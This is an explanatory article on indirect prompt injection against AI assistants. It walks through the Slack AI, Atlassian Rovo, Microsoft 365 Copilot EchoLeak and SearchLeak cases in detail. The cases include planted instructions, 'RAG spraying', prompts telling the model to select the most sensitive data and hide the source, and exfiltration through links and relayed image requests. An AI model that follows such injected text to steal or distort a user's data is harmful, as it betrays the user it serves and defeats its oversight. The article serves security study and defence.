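# Turning an AI assistant's retrieval and summarisation against its user

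## How an assistant's search and summary features can be redirected

An AI assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT or Gemini is a chat program that runs on a large language model. Many people now give their assistant access to their mail, files, calendars, chat messages and sometimes code so that they no longer have to remember where anything is. When a user asks about a lease, for example, the assistant searches several of these sources and answers in a short paragraph.

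An outsider can turn an assistant's search and summary features against the user by putting instructions in text that the assistant will later read. If the assistant follows them, it searches the user's material for the outsider, summarises what it finds and sends the result out. Ordinary access controls don't detect this because the outsider never logs in and the assistant uses only permissions that the user legitimately holds.

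### From a question to an answer

A language model has no built-in access to anyone's inbox, so the application around it has to supply the relevant pieces. According to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?*, Copilot's sources include the user's emails, files, chats and meetings, the public web, and anything the user attaches. Microsoft calls tying an answer to such material "grounding". Researchers call the general technique retrieval-augmented generation, a term from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). In that paper's design, a retriever scores stored passages against the query and keeps the top few, and a generator writes its output from the query and those passages.

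Retrieval is the step in which the assistant looks for passages relevant to a request. Current assistants compare meanings as well as matching keywords. Microsoft describes an index for Copilot that turns each item into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. A search for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor can therefore find one containing "elated" or "amazed".

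In a simplified example, three numbers record how much a text concerns property, money and food. Real vectors are far longer, and their numbers have no readable meaning. The user asks what rent the firm agreed for Harbour Street, and the application turns this request into the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). It then scores each of the three passages in the mailbox by multiplying the passage's numbers by the matching numbers in the request and adding the products. All the vectors have length 1, so a score of 1 means that the passage and the request point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

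| Passage | Sender | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of the Harbour Street rent | Letting agent | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| "Harbour Street: revised schedule" | Unknown outside address | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.94 |
| Cost of Friday's lunch order | Colleague | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.17 |

If the application keeps the two highest-scoring emails, it keeps both Harbour Street emails and drops the lunch order. The sender column doesn't affect the score, so a stranger who can guess what the user will ask about can write an email that scores well.

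The application now copies the two emails into the context window, the single stretch of text that the model reads before it answers. The window also contains the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The model uses all of this together to write its answer, and ordinarily the user gets a correct sentence about the rent.

Microsoft stresses that the index returns only content the user already has permission to open. That rule keeps one employee's files from surfacing in another's answers. It does not stop the email from the unknown address, because users have permission to read their own mail and the rule does not consider who wrote it.

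### Why instructions and data run together

Developers try to keep the parts of the context window distinct. They wrap each part in role tags, which label it as the developer's instructions, the user's request or material from a tool, and they train the model to rank these differently. The model should use a retrieved email to inform its answer without following any instructions in it. But the tags and text reach the model as one sequence, and the model performs the same operation on all of it, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C concludes that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

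*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) has since located the failure more precisely through laboratory work. The researchers trained small classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activations, which role the model is representing at each token. They trained them on identical web text wrapped in each kind of role tag, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran a conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, a model anyone can download and inspect. The classifiers gave the passages of model reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the tags were correct, and 83% when there were no tags. The figure was 85% again when the whole conversation was inside tags marking it as the user's words, which showed that the sytle of the writing had more influence than the tags.

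Ye and colleagues also ran a test closer to the case of a retrieved email, in which they labelled text phrased like a user's message as tool output. If the labels had worked, the classifiers would have assigned almost no probability to "user", but in three of the models they assigned it between 79% and 88%.

This evidence comes from models whose internals researchers can inspect, and it applies to closed commercial assistants only by inference. It agrees with older tests of behaviour. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) scored models by how often they treated a test instruction placed in data as data instead of carrying it out. Scores ranged from 13.3% to 73.2%, and the more capable models within a family tended to do worse. Those models are long out of date. Most of the newer ones that Ye and colleagues tested ignored a plainly worded injection nearly every time, but their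 compliance rose steeply when the wording, which an attacker can choose, was changed.

### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions (the injected text) in content that an assistant will later read, so that it treats them as if its user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the attack its standard name in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the chatbot. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an assistant with retrieval also reads text by people who have no access to the assistant.

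To test the idea, the researchers built mock assistants on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, fetching web pages, reading and sending email, consulting an address book and keeping notes. The tools returned prepared content and touched no real systems. In one run, an incoming email caused the assistant to read the address book and forward the same email to the people in it. The researchers also tested a live product, Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. Invisible text on a page led the chatbot to draw out the user's name and profession through small talk, then offer a link containing the name. The injected instructions were to be persuasive without arousing suspicion, and they didn't specify a topic or technique.

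In other tests that targeted search and summary directly, Bing Chat gave false summaries of its own search results. When instructed to exclude *The New York Times*, it left the paper out of a news summary. When the user asked about the omission, it ran more searches to find material that discredited the paper. An attacker can therefore distort what a user learns from an assistant even without stealing any data.

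Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates, tested their Bing Chat injections only on local pages, and had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot. They predicted, but did not demonstrate, that an assistant could read a hostile email, collect the user's personal data and email it out. They observed that their injections often worked at the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes, and that stating a goal could be enough because the model worked out the steps.

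Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. In jailbreaking, a user tries to get a model to produce something that its maker trained it to refuse. In indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the request may be one that no safety training covers. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, worries that developers who mix them up will dismiss injection as a problem of chatbots embarrassing their vendors (Willison, 2024). *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats injection and jailbreaking as separate stages of an attack, and notes that injection alone may suffice when the injected request is for something the model would do under benign conditions. Searching a mailbox and summarising the results are routine tasks for an assistant, so training a model to refuse questions about bombs does not stop an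 attacker from requesting them.

### Five steps, each with an ordinary feature

When the target is the user's own data, the attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker plants text. This takes only a feature that lets outsiders reach the user: an inbox, a calendar invitation, a shared document, a public page.
2. The assistant retrieves the text. Similarity search does this when the user asks about a nearby subject, as with the second Harbour Street email. Until then the text lies dormant among the user's other material.
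3. The assistant searches for what the attacker wants. The injected text describes the target, and the search tool that served the user's question runs again with a different query. Sometimes no second search is necessary, because the valuable passage is already in the context window. In the toy example the agreed rent sits right beside the stranger's email.
4. The assistant selects and condenses. Here summarisation does the work, picking the few relevant lines out of long threads and putting them in whatever form the injected text requests.
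5. The result leaves through an outbound channel, meaning any route by which data can get out of the assistant: a link, an image request, an email, a shared record, a piece of code that the assistant runs. Security researchers call this step exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone who has no right to it.

None of these features is a defect, taken alone. Removing search or summary would remove the product.

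A conventional thief of office data has to get in, usually with a password or through a software flaw, then learn how the organisation files things and copy the data, often taking a great deal and sorting it later. An attacker who redirects an assistant can have it do most of this. The attacker needs no account, because the search runs in the user's own session. The attacker also doesn't need to know which folder holds the salary figures, or even that a folder exists, because a search by meaning can find material from a description.

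Brodt and colleagues observe that reconnaissance comes before the break-in in conventional intrusions but can come afterwards here, when the injected text makes the model report which files and tools it can access. They add that many attacks skip this step because the attacker already knows the product and has chosen the target in advance.

Avoiding bulk copying may help an attacker most by making the theft harder to detect. A monitoring system can notice ten thousand files leaving a network, but the assistant can pick out a login code or a deal price and send only that, in a single web address. One planted document can also work against every user whose assistant retrieves it.

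The attacker gives up control over whether the attack works. The text may never come up in a search, or the model may ignore it when it does. Brodt and colleagues list non-determinism among the differences between prompt injection and older injection attacks, in which the same input gives the same result each time. This is a serious drawback for a targeted theft on a deadline, but it matters much less to someone who can send the same email to a thousand people.

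### The confused deputy

Since the 1980s, computer security researchers have used the term "confused deputy" for a program whose authority is misdirected in this way. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

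The compiler had permission to overwrite that file, which the user lacked, and it did so on the user's behalf. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who licensed it, with no way to indicate which one it was using for a given action. A confused deputy is any program with legitimate authority that a less privileged party tricks into using that authority for the party's own ends.

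An assistant with access to a mailbox fits the description well, because it can read the user's mail and the stranger who sent the Harbour Street email cannot. If anything, the assistant is easier to misuse than Hardy's deputy. Hardy's user needed an account on the machine and the name of the billing file, while a stranger writing to an assistant needs neither.

The analogy does not extend to Hardy's remedy, the capability, which is a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The operators would give the compiler a token for the statistics file, and each user would supply a token for the debugging file. A user with no right to the billing records would have no token for them. This works because separate parts of the compiler's code write the statistics and the debugging output, so the programmer can attach the right token to each. Nothing inside a language model separates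 the user's request from the stranger's as reliably, so there is no fixed place to attach the user's authority to one and withhold it from the other.

David C makes the same argument by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, the older attack that Willison named it after. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website carelessly inserts a visitor's text into a query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command. Language models do not separate commands from data in this way. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs, where a candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to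 discount instructions inside it, or scan it for suspicious phrases. Each measure makes the attack less likely to succeed, but none adds that separation to the underlying technology.

David C therefore proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limiting the damage instead of waiting for a cure. In some places he says the risk "can't be mitigated", and in others that there is a good chance it never will be. The weaker claim seems right, since the way current models work doesn't rule out a fix in every later design. The claim also applies only to the model. Ordinary code outside it can still block an email, and he recommends safeguards of that kind. His comparison with SQL injection is less comforting, because that attack dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when websites already depended on databases and few had protected them.

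### The lethal trifecta, and a pattern without an agreed name

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies three capabilities that together leave an assistant open to this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. An attacker can exploit this combination, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta, by placing instructions in the untrusted content that direct the assistant to retrieve private data and send it to the attacker.

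The combination is easy to assemble by accident. Access to email gives an assistant both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can write to the address. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as external communication, including one that loads an image or shows a link for the user to click. Users also build the trifecta themselves through connectors, which let an assistant read and sometimes write to another service, and through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for attaching outside tools and data sources. Each tool may be harmless alone, and no vendor oversees the combination.

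Willison lists fourteen products with flaws of this type between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q, Slack and Grok. By his account, the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. The models remained as susceptible to injected text as before. The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it does not cover false summaries, which need no external communication. It also does not measure how likely a theft is, since the model still has to comply with the injected text.

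There is no settled name for attacks in which injected text turns an assistant's own search and summary features against its user. The security group Aim Labs proposed "LLM Scope Violation" when it disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cato Networks (2025) defines this as instructions from an untrusted input making the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. The definition covers reading private data but not sending it out. Brodt and colleagues prefer "promptware", meaning prompts that behave like malware, whether they are used to steal files, open smart windows or empty a cryptocurrency wallet. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, traces every attack on agents' tools in the survey to "principal trust inversion", where a principal is the party an agent is supposed to act for. That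 term describes a cause, and it rests on one author's classification of 116 papers. Most incident reports use "prompt injection", which describes how the attacker got in but not what the assistant then did.

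## Slack AI: a public message and a private channel

*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published by the AI security firm PromptArmor on 20 August 2024, describes one of the smallest complete examples of such a theft. The attack needs only two chat messages and a question. Its target was Slack AI, which answers questions about a company's messages in the workplace chat service Slack.

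A company's Slack workspace is divided into channels. Every member can search and read the public channels, including those they have never joined, but only a private channel's members can read it. Some people keep a private channel to themselves as a notebook. In PromptArmor's demonstration, one such channel held an API key, a string of characters that a program uses to prove it may access a service. Anyone who obtains the key can usually use the service as if they were the key's owner.

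### How the key got out

This example uses invented names. A developer keeps QM-7731, a key for a mapping service called Quillmap, in a private channel with no other members. An attacker in the same workspace creates a public channel, also with no other members, and posts what looks like a note about the Quillmap key. The note includes instructions to answer anyone who asks for the key with an error and a link to log in again, with the key in the link's URL. Because the attacker doesn't know the key, the note uses a placeholder and includes an instruction to replace it with the real key.

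The developer later asks Slack AI for the key. Slack AI searches everything the developer can read, including the private channel and every public channel, and puts both messages into the same context window.

| Text | Whose words | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| "Quillmap key: QM-7731" | The developer's | Only the developer, in the private channel |
| A post about the Quillmap key, with directions for answering questions about it | The attacker's | Any member who searches the public channels |
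| "What is my Quillmap key?" | The developer's | Slack AI |
| An error notice and a login link whose address contains QM-7731 | The attacker's notice and address, with the developer's key filled in by Slack AI | The developer |
| A request for that address, QM-7731 included | Sent by the developer's browser on a click | The attacker's web server |

The last row works because a web address can contain more than the location of a page. For example, the address of a search results page often includes the words that the user typed. A browser sends all of this to the site's server when it opens the link. Servers routinely log the addresses that visitors request, so the attacker only has to read the log.

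This attack skips one of the five steps described earlier, the separate search for valuable data, because the developer's own question retrieves the key. PromptArmor argued that an attacker would not need to know which secrets a company had. The question about one key also brought up other messages about API keys, which suggested that a planted message might not have to name its target. That is plausible, but PromptArmor's own message named the service, so the demonstration shows only that an attacker who guesses what a colleague will ask about can get the answer.

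The victim would also have had trouble working out what had happened. Slack AI adds numbered citations to its answers, and according to PromptArmor it should cite every message that contributed. In the key demonstration it cited only the developer's own private channel, so following the citation would not have led to the attacker's post. That post did not appear on the first page of search results either.

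In a second demonstration, the user asked Slack AI to summarise messages from a particular person, such as their manager. The attacker's post named that person, and Slack AI's answer included a link to a page the attacker controlled. As in ordinary phishing, the page tries to get the victim to type in a password, but here the link came from the company's own assistant. This time Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel, and PromptArmor concluded that the citations varied more or less at random. PromptArmor didn't report how many times it ran either demonstration or how often they failed.

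### What Slack intended and what went wrong

The retrieval worked as Slack had designed it. The developer was entitled to read the private channel, and could also read the attacker's public channel without joining it, which Slack told PromptArmor was "intended behavior". This is a reasonable feature, since it lets a new employee find an answer in a channel they didn't know existed.

As with the Harbour Street email, stricter enforcement of those permissions would have made no difference. The attacker never opened the private channel, and Slack AI showed the developer only what the developer was allowed to see.

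The model mistakenly followed instructions in a retrieved message, which PromptArmor called the core of the issue. Slack's application made this exploitable by displaying a working link to an outside site, using an address the model had composed from private text. The second problem is easier to fix, because ordinary code can inspect a link before showing it. The missing citation was also a fault because it made the theft harder to discover, but the theft didn't depend on it.

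### Slack's first reply and its patch

PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on 14 August 2024. The next day, in reply to a request for more information, it sent more videos and screenshots and said it intended to publish. On 19 August, after another exchange of questions, Slack replied that it had found the evidence insufficient. Slack said that the information requested in the first video had been in a public channel, which every member of the workspace can search.

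Slack's reply was correct that colleagues could read public messages, but PromptArmor's complaint was that someone could use a public message to send a private one out of the company. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the nature and severity of the problem. The first video may have added to the confusion, since by Slack's account its citation pointed to a public channel, whereas the citation in the published example points to the private one. PromptArmor praised Slack's security team for responding promptly and trying to understand.

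PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August. Slack (2024) announced the next day that it had investigated and had deployed a patch on the 20th. SC Media dates the patch to the 21st and reports that Slack would not directly confirm that it had patched the issue PromptArmor described. It almost certainly had, because the announcement refers to a researcher's blog post of 20 August about Slack AI. Slack did not say what the patch changed, so outsiders can't tell whether Slack restricted links, altered the model's instructions or did something else.

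The two companies also described the severity differently. PromptArmor wrote that attackers could "steal anything a user puts in a private Slack channel". Slack wrote that someone with an account in the same workspace could phish users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access. In a separate statement to the trade publication ITPro, printed in *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, Slack referred to tricking a user into "sharing sensitive data".

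PromptArmor's version claims more than its evidence supports, which was one key that leaked when its owner asked Slack AI for it. Slack's version is misleading in a different way. Phishing victims normally type a secret into the attacker's page, and may notice that the page looks wrong. Here the key is already in the link, so the developer gives it away just by clicking.

Slack was right that the circumstances were limited. The attacker needed an account in the workspace, and would probably be a colleague or someone who had taken over a colleague's account. The victim had to ask about the right subject and then click a link. SC Media adds that posting in public could get the attacker caught. But PromptArmor had already pointed out that large companies have far more channels than anyone can follow, and that a channel with one member appears only to people who search for it.

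On 14 August, the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files as well as messages, so an attacker might no longer need an account. An outsider could hide instructions in a PDF, perhaps in white text on a white page, and wait for an employee to download it and upload it to Slack. PromptArmor considered this highly likely to work, but had finished its tests before the change. It recommended that administrators turn off the new file feature, which Slack allowed. Slack did not respond to SC Media's question about files.

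### Atlassian's Rovo: no link to click

Two years later the same firm demonstrated an attack that used a file of this kind against Rovo, Atlassian's assistant. Rovo works across Atlassian's Jira, which teams use to track tasks as "tickets", and Confluence, which stores their shared documents. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published on 5 August 2026, a user uploads a document called "Backlog Guide", which contains hidden instructions from the attacker, and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets.

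Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, which is appropriate for the request. It then adds what it finds to the URL of the attacker's site and opens that URL without anyone having to approve or click anything. The site's log records the tickets and the text of the documents. A user who returns to the chat later sees sensible suggestions for their tickets and no trace of the theft.

Unlike Slack AI, Rovo has a tool for opening web pages. In the Slack demonstration, Slack AI could only write a link, so the attacker needed the developer to send the request by clicking it. A wary developer might have stopped at an unexpected error message. Rovo both wrote the address and sent the request, so the attack could work without the user seeing anything odd. PromptArmor traced the flaw to the lack of any check on whether Rovo had composed the address it was opening.

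The attacker also no longer needed an account. PromptArmor's example assumes that the user found the file online. The firm says the instructions could also arrive in a customer's support ticket or through a connected service, but its published demonstration used only the file. The attacker obtained tickets and documents, whereas the Slack demonstration yielded only one key. The model made the same underlying mistake in both cases, and the comparison shows how much an attacker gains when an assistant can fetch pages as well as write answers. Because these are two products from two vendors, it can't show how assistants in general developed between 2024 and 2026.

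PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, a term for attacks that require only that the victim use the assistant normally. The Hacker News (2026) objects that the label doesn't fit cleanly, because the victim still has to give Rovo the poisoned file and make a request. The label is defensible, since uploading a file and asking for help with it are ordinary uses, but the attack still depends on the victim to supply the file, unlike one delivered by unsolicited email.

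Atlassian lets organisations stop Rovo from searching the web, but PromptArmor reports that this setting doesn't prevent the leak. Rovo has separate tools for finding pages and opening them, and the setting removes only the first. Rovo can still contact an outside site if it has the address, which the hidden instructions supply. The Hacker News points out that Atlassian's documentation doesn't specify whether the setting is supposed to cover requests that Rovo composes and sends on its own. Nobody appears to have publicly reproduced the bypass, which only PromptArmor has reported.

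### Whether Atlassian has fixed it

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It followed up on 4 June and 29 July, heard nothing more, and published on 5 August, saying that Rovo "remains vulnerable". The Hacker News could not confirm a repair as of 8 August, and Atlassian does not appear to have announced one by early October, though it may have changed Rovo without saying so. PromptArmor's is the only public account of how Atlassian handled the report.

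Atlassian has fixed a different flaw in Rovo that is easy to mistake for this one. The security firm Varonis found that a link to Rovo could contain a complete prompt, which Rovo would run with the privileges of whoever clicked the link. Varonis' *RovoBlast* gives the flaw its name and calls Rovo's guardrails on untrusted prompts "almost non-existent". The researcher who reported the flaw used it to extract a private API key from Confluence. Atlassian made the fix on its own servers on 8 July 2026 and paid a $6,000 reward.

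Neither company states in its account whether the July repair affected instructions hidden in files. PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable when it published four weeks later. This suggests that the repair did not help, if PromptArmor had retested Rovo after the repair.

Customers have no patch to install for either flaw. The Hacker News suggests that organisations worried about the file attack restrict which apps and groups can use Rovo, which is on by default in Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans. Blocking Rovo in one Jira app may not be enough, because its search and chat stay available as long as another Jira app on the same site allows them. Neither PromptArmor nor Varonis reported evidence that anyone had used these techniques against a real organisation.

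## Microsoft 365 Copilot: from EchoLeak to ReLeak

Rovo leaked data only after its user had uploaded the hostile file. Microsoft 365 Copilot, by contrast, searches its user's mailbox, where anyone who knows the address can place text. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, built an attack that used one email from an outside sender to get private data onto that sender's server. The victim did not have to open the email or click anything. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE catalogue, the public register of software flaws.

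Only an organisation's own employees can use its Copilot, but outsiders can still write something that it will read. Ravia (2025) points out in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that Copilot draws on the user's mailbox, along with OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. An outsider can therefore reach Copilot by emailing an employee.

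### An email written to match many questions

In the Slack demonstration, the attacker had to guess which key a colleague would ask about. Aim Labs also considered studying the target to predict their questions, but Ravia judged that this would work poorly. Copilot retrieves a short email on one subject only when the user asks about something close to it.

Aim Labs therefore wrote a very long email. Search systems commonly split long documents into pieces and index each piece separately, so they can match a question to a single paragraph. Aim Labs disguised the email as a collection of workplace guides on topics such as starting a new job, common HR questions and leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions under each heading. Copilot would then retrieve the instructions along with whichever guide matched the user's question. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying" (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented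 generation).

In the Harbour Street example, the stranger's email about the property scored 0.94 against the question about rent. It would score 0 against a question purely about food, with the vector (0, 0, 1), and the assistant wouldn't retrieve it. If the stranger adds a passage about catering with the vector (0, 0.28, 0.96), that passage scores 0.96 against the food question, and the assistant retrieves the email for both questions. Real vectors have far more than three numbers, so no email can cover every question. But employees ask their assistants about a fairly predictable set of subjects, and a few dozen headings could cover many of them.

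Aim Labs did not know exactly how Copilot's retrieval worked, including which model produced its vectors. It had thought of a more technical way to spread the copies but could not tune it without that information. The plain collection of guides was still enough to make Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics. Ravia does not say how many questions Aim Labs tried or how many of them brought up the email.

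### Letting the model choose what to steal

Once the email was in the context window, the attacker needed Copilot to find something worth taking, without having seen the victim's files or knowing what else Copilot had just retrieved. Aim Labs handled this with one sentence instructing the model to take the most sensitive secret or personal information from the documents and earlier messages in its context.

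Suppose, to invent a case, that a personnel manager asks Copilot how much notice an employee must give before taking leave. Copilot puts these items into the context window:

- the company's leave policy;
- an email in which an employee named Dana explains that she needs time off for an operation;
- an earlier request in the same chat, for help with wording a letter to eleven people who will lose their jobs in March;
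- the part of the stranger's email that poses as a guide to leave.

A conventional data-stealing program has to be told in advance what to look for, perhaps the word "password" or a string of digits shaped like a card number, and nothing on this list would match those patterns. The model can identify the operation and the job losses as sensitive, and the leave policy as not, without a rule, because it has learned from a vast amount of text what people prefer to keep private, so the attacker doesn't have to know that the company is planning redundancies.

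Copilot uses much the same judgement when it summarises. To condense forty messages into a paragraph, a model has to select the lines that matter to the person asking. The injected sentence only changes the standard for selection from "most useful to the user" to "most sensitive". A model worse at recognising confidential material would also be worse at warning a user who was about to share it.

Selection also makes the stolen data small enough to send. The attack was meant to send the data out inside a web address, which can hold some text but not a whole mailbox. With so little room, an attacker gains much more from one well-chosen line than from whatever text comes first.

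However, the attacker has to accept the model's choice, and the model can choose only from what is in its context window. Ravia lists the material at risk as the chat history, anything Copilot had fetched for the user, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. That is much less than everything the user can open. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, write more broadly that the email could make Copilot access internal files, but in the attack they describe, the user asks for the sensitive information first. In both accounts, the victim's own question triggered the search, as it had in Slack. But the email stayed in the mailbox, so later questions could presumably retrieve it again and expose different material.

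### A trusted service as relay

Microsoft had several protections to stop an outside email from getting data sent to an outside server. One was a filter meant to catch injected instructions before they reached the model, but it failed to stop this email. The attack then had to get the chosen item from Copilot's answer to the outside server.

Aim Labs first tried the method used against Slack AI, which puts the stolen data in the address of a link. Copilot removes links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed some ways of writing a link, so the attack worked if the user clicked.

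The researchers removed the need for a click by having Copilot write an image into its answer. When a browser displays a page with an image, it automatically fetches the image from its address. If the address contains information about Dana's operation, the request sends that information to the server, even if no image exists there.

Microsoft had prepared for this too. Copilot's page has a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images, and an attacker's server isn't on the list. Many of Microsoft's own services are, and some of them will fetch material from another address on request. Aim Labs found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to a site run by the attacker. A Teams service worked without an invitation. The victim's browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request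 on to the attacker's server with the stolen item still in the address.

The policy governed only the first of those two requests. Teams, which was on the list, had become a second confused deputy through which a request could reach an address that would never have been listed.

The user would have had little evidence of the attack afterwards. Slack AI had left the attacker's message out of its citations apparently at random, but the EchoLeak email contained an instruction telling Copilot not to mention the email. Reddy and Gujral observe that the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

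### "LLM scope violation"

Ravia calls the sentence about the most sensitive item the "core red flag" in the chain. Through that sentence, an email from outside the organisation directed the model to information that wasn't in the email. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation". The term is based on the principle of least privilege, the computer security rule that each part of a system should be able to reach only what its job requires. Under that rule, an email from a stranger should have no influence over what happens to internal documents.

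Ravia compares the EchoLeak email to a program with few privileges that uses a "suid binary", in this case the model, to reach things it couldn't reach alone. A Unix program normally runs with the permissions of whoever starts it, but a suid program runs with those of its owner, who is often the administrator. The standard example is the tool for changing passwords. Ordinary users can't edit the system's password file directly, but they can run this tool, which changes only their own entry. Attackers have long looked for mistakes in such programs, because a mistake that lets them change the wrong entry gives them the administrator's powers.

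This is the same problem as Hardy's compiler, and the comparison has the same weakness. The operating system identifies who started the password tool, but the model has no reliable way to identify who wrote a given sentence in its context window.

Although "indirect prompt injection" already covers what happened in Copilot, Ravia hopes that a narrower term will lead to narrower defences. These would look for untrusted text that directs the assistant to trusted data, and wouldn't have to recognise malicious wording. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than it can hold, offer a precedent. Engineers named one kind the stack overflow and devised a specific defence for it, the stack canary, which is a known value placed beside the data at risk. If the value changes, the program has overrun its space and can stop.

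Software that blocked every connection between outside text and internal data would stop EchoLeak, but it would also block a fair amount of office work, because users often want Copilot to make those connections. Someone who asks Copilot to check a supplier's invoice against the original order wants it to use an outside email to choose which internal file to open. An employee might also ask Copilot to draft a reply to a customer who wants a delivery date. Aim Labs' definition makes an exception for the user's "explicit consent", but that employee has consented to a reply without approving each fact in it. Aim Security also had something to gain from the new category, since Ravia's report ends by offering the firm's own guardrail against it.

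### Repair, disclosure and how new it was

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began repairs in the spring, completed a fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs disclosed the flaw. Customers did not have to install anything, and Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

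Reddy and Gujral describe some of Microsoft's changes. Copilot began to strip certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from the material Copilot uses in some contexts. The second measure addresses the cause more directly, but it makes Copilot less useful to a sales department, for example, if it can't read mail from customers.

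The flaw scored 9.3 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Fortune (2025), which had the story in advance, called it the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent, while Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. These judgements are compatible. The outbound channel was familiar, and Greshake and colleagues had predicted theft by email two years earlier. Ravia made a more specific claim to novelty, that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to the malicious material or let the attacker take only a narrow kind of data, and that EchoLeak had neither restriction.

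Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle, and it was one in the sense that it worked on a live commercial product. But nobody has identified a victim, and Microsoft confirmed to Aim Labs that the flaw had affected no customers.

### SearchLeak: an instruction inside a link

A year later Varonis, the firm that found RovoBlast, took data from Copilot with an instruction that did not have to pass through the mailbox. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, concerns Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, meetings and files. As with RovoBlast, a link could carry a complete prompt, because the search page's address can include a query and Copilot ran whatever was there when the page opened.

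An attacker could therefore write a prompt, put it in a link to Microsoft's real website and send the link by email or chat. Phishing filters pay close attention to a link's domain, and this one belonged to Microsoft. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot searched their mailbox, took an email's title and put it in the address of an image.

The email title in Varonis's example contained a security code. Many services email such codes to confirm that the person logging in owns the account, and the codes often stay valid for several minutes. An attacker trying to get into one of the victim's other accounts could request a code and have Copilot fetch it.

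Two older kinds of flaw completed the chain. Microsoft converted Copilot's answers to plain text so that the browser wouldn't load any images in them, but only after each answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so it had already requested the image by then. The content security policy should have stopped that request from reaching an outside server, but it allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address it receives. Bing therefore relayed the request, as Teams had in EchoLeak.

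EchoLeak's injected text came from a retrieved email, so a model that reliably ignored instructions in emails would have been safe. Ignoring instructions in retrieved text, however reliably, would not have stopped SearchLeak, because the attacker's words arrived in the place reserved for the user's request and the application labelled them as the user's. The application wrongly treated a click as proof that the user had written the prompt. Ordinary code can correct this, for instance by showing the query and waiting for the user to confirm it, though Varonis does not say which fix Microsoft chose.

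The prompt in a SearchLeak link also let the attacker specify what Copilot searched for, whereas EchoLeak could take only what Copilot had retrieved for the victim's own question. Varonis lists email contents, meeting notes, salary data and acquisition plans among the material at risk. Its worked example extracts only an email's title, but the longer list is plausible because Copilot searches with all of the user's permissions.

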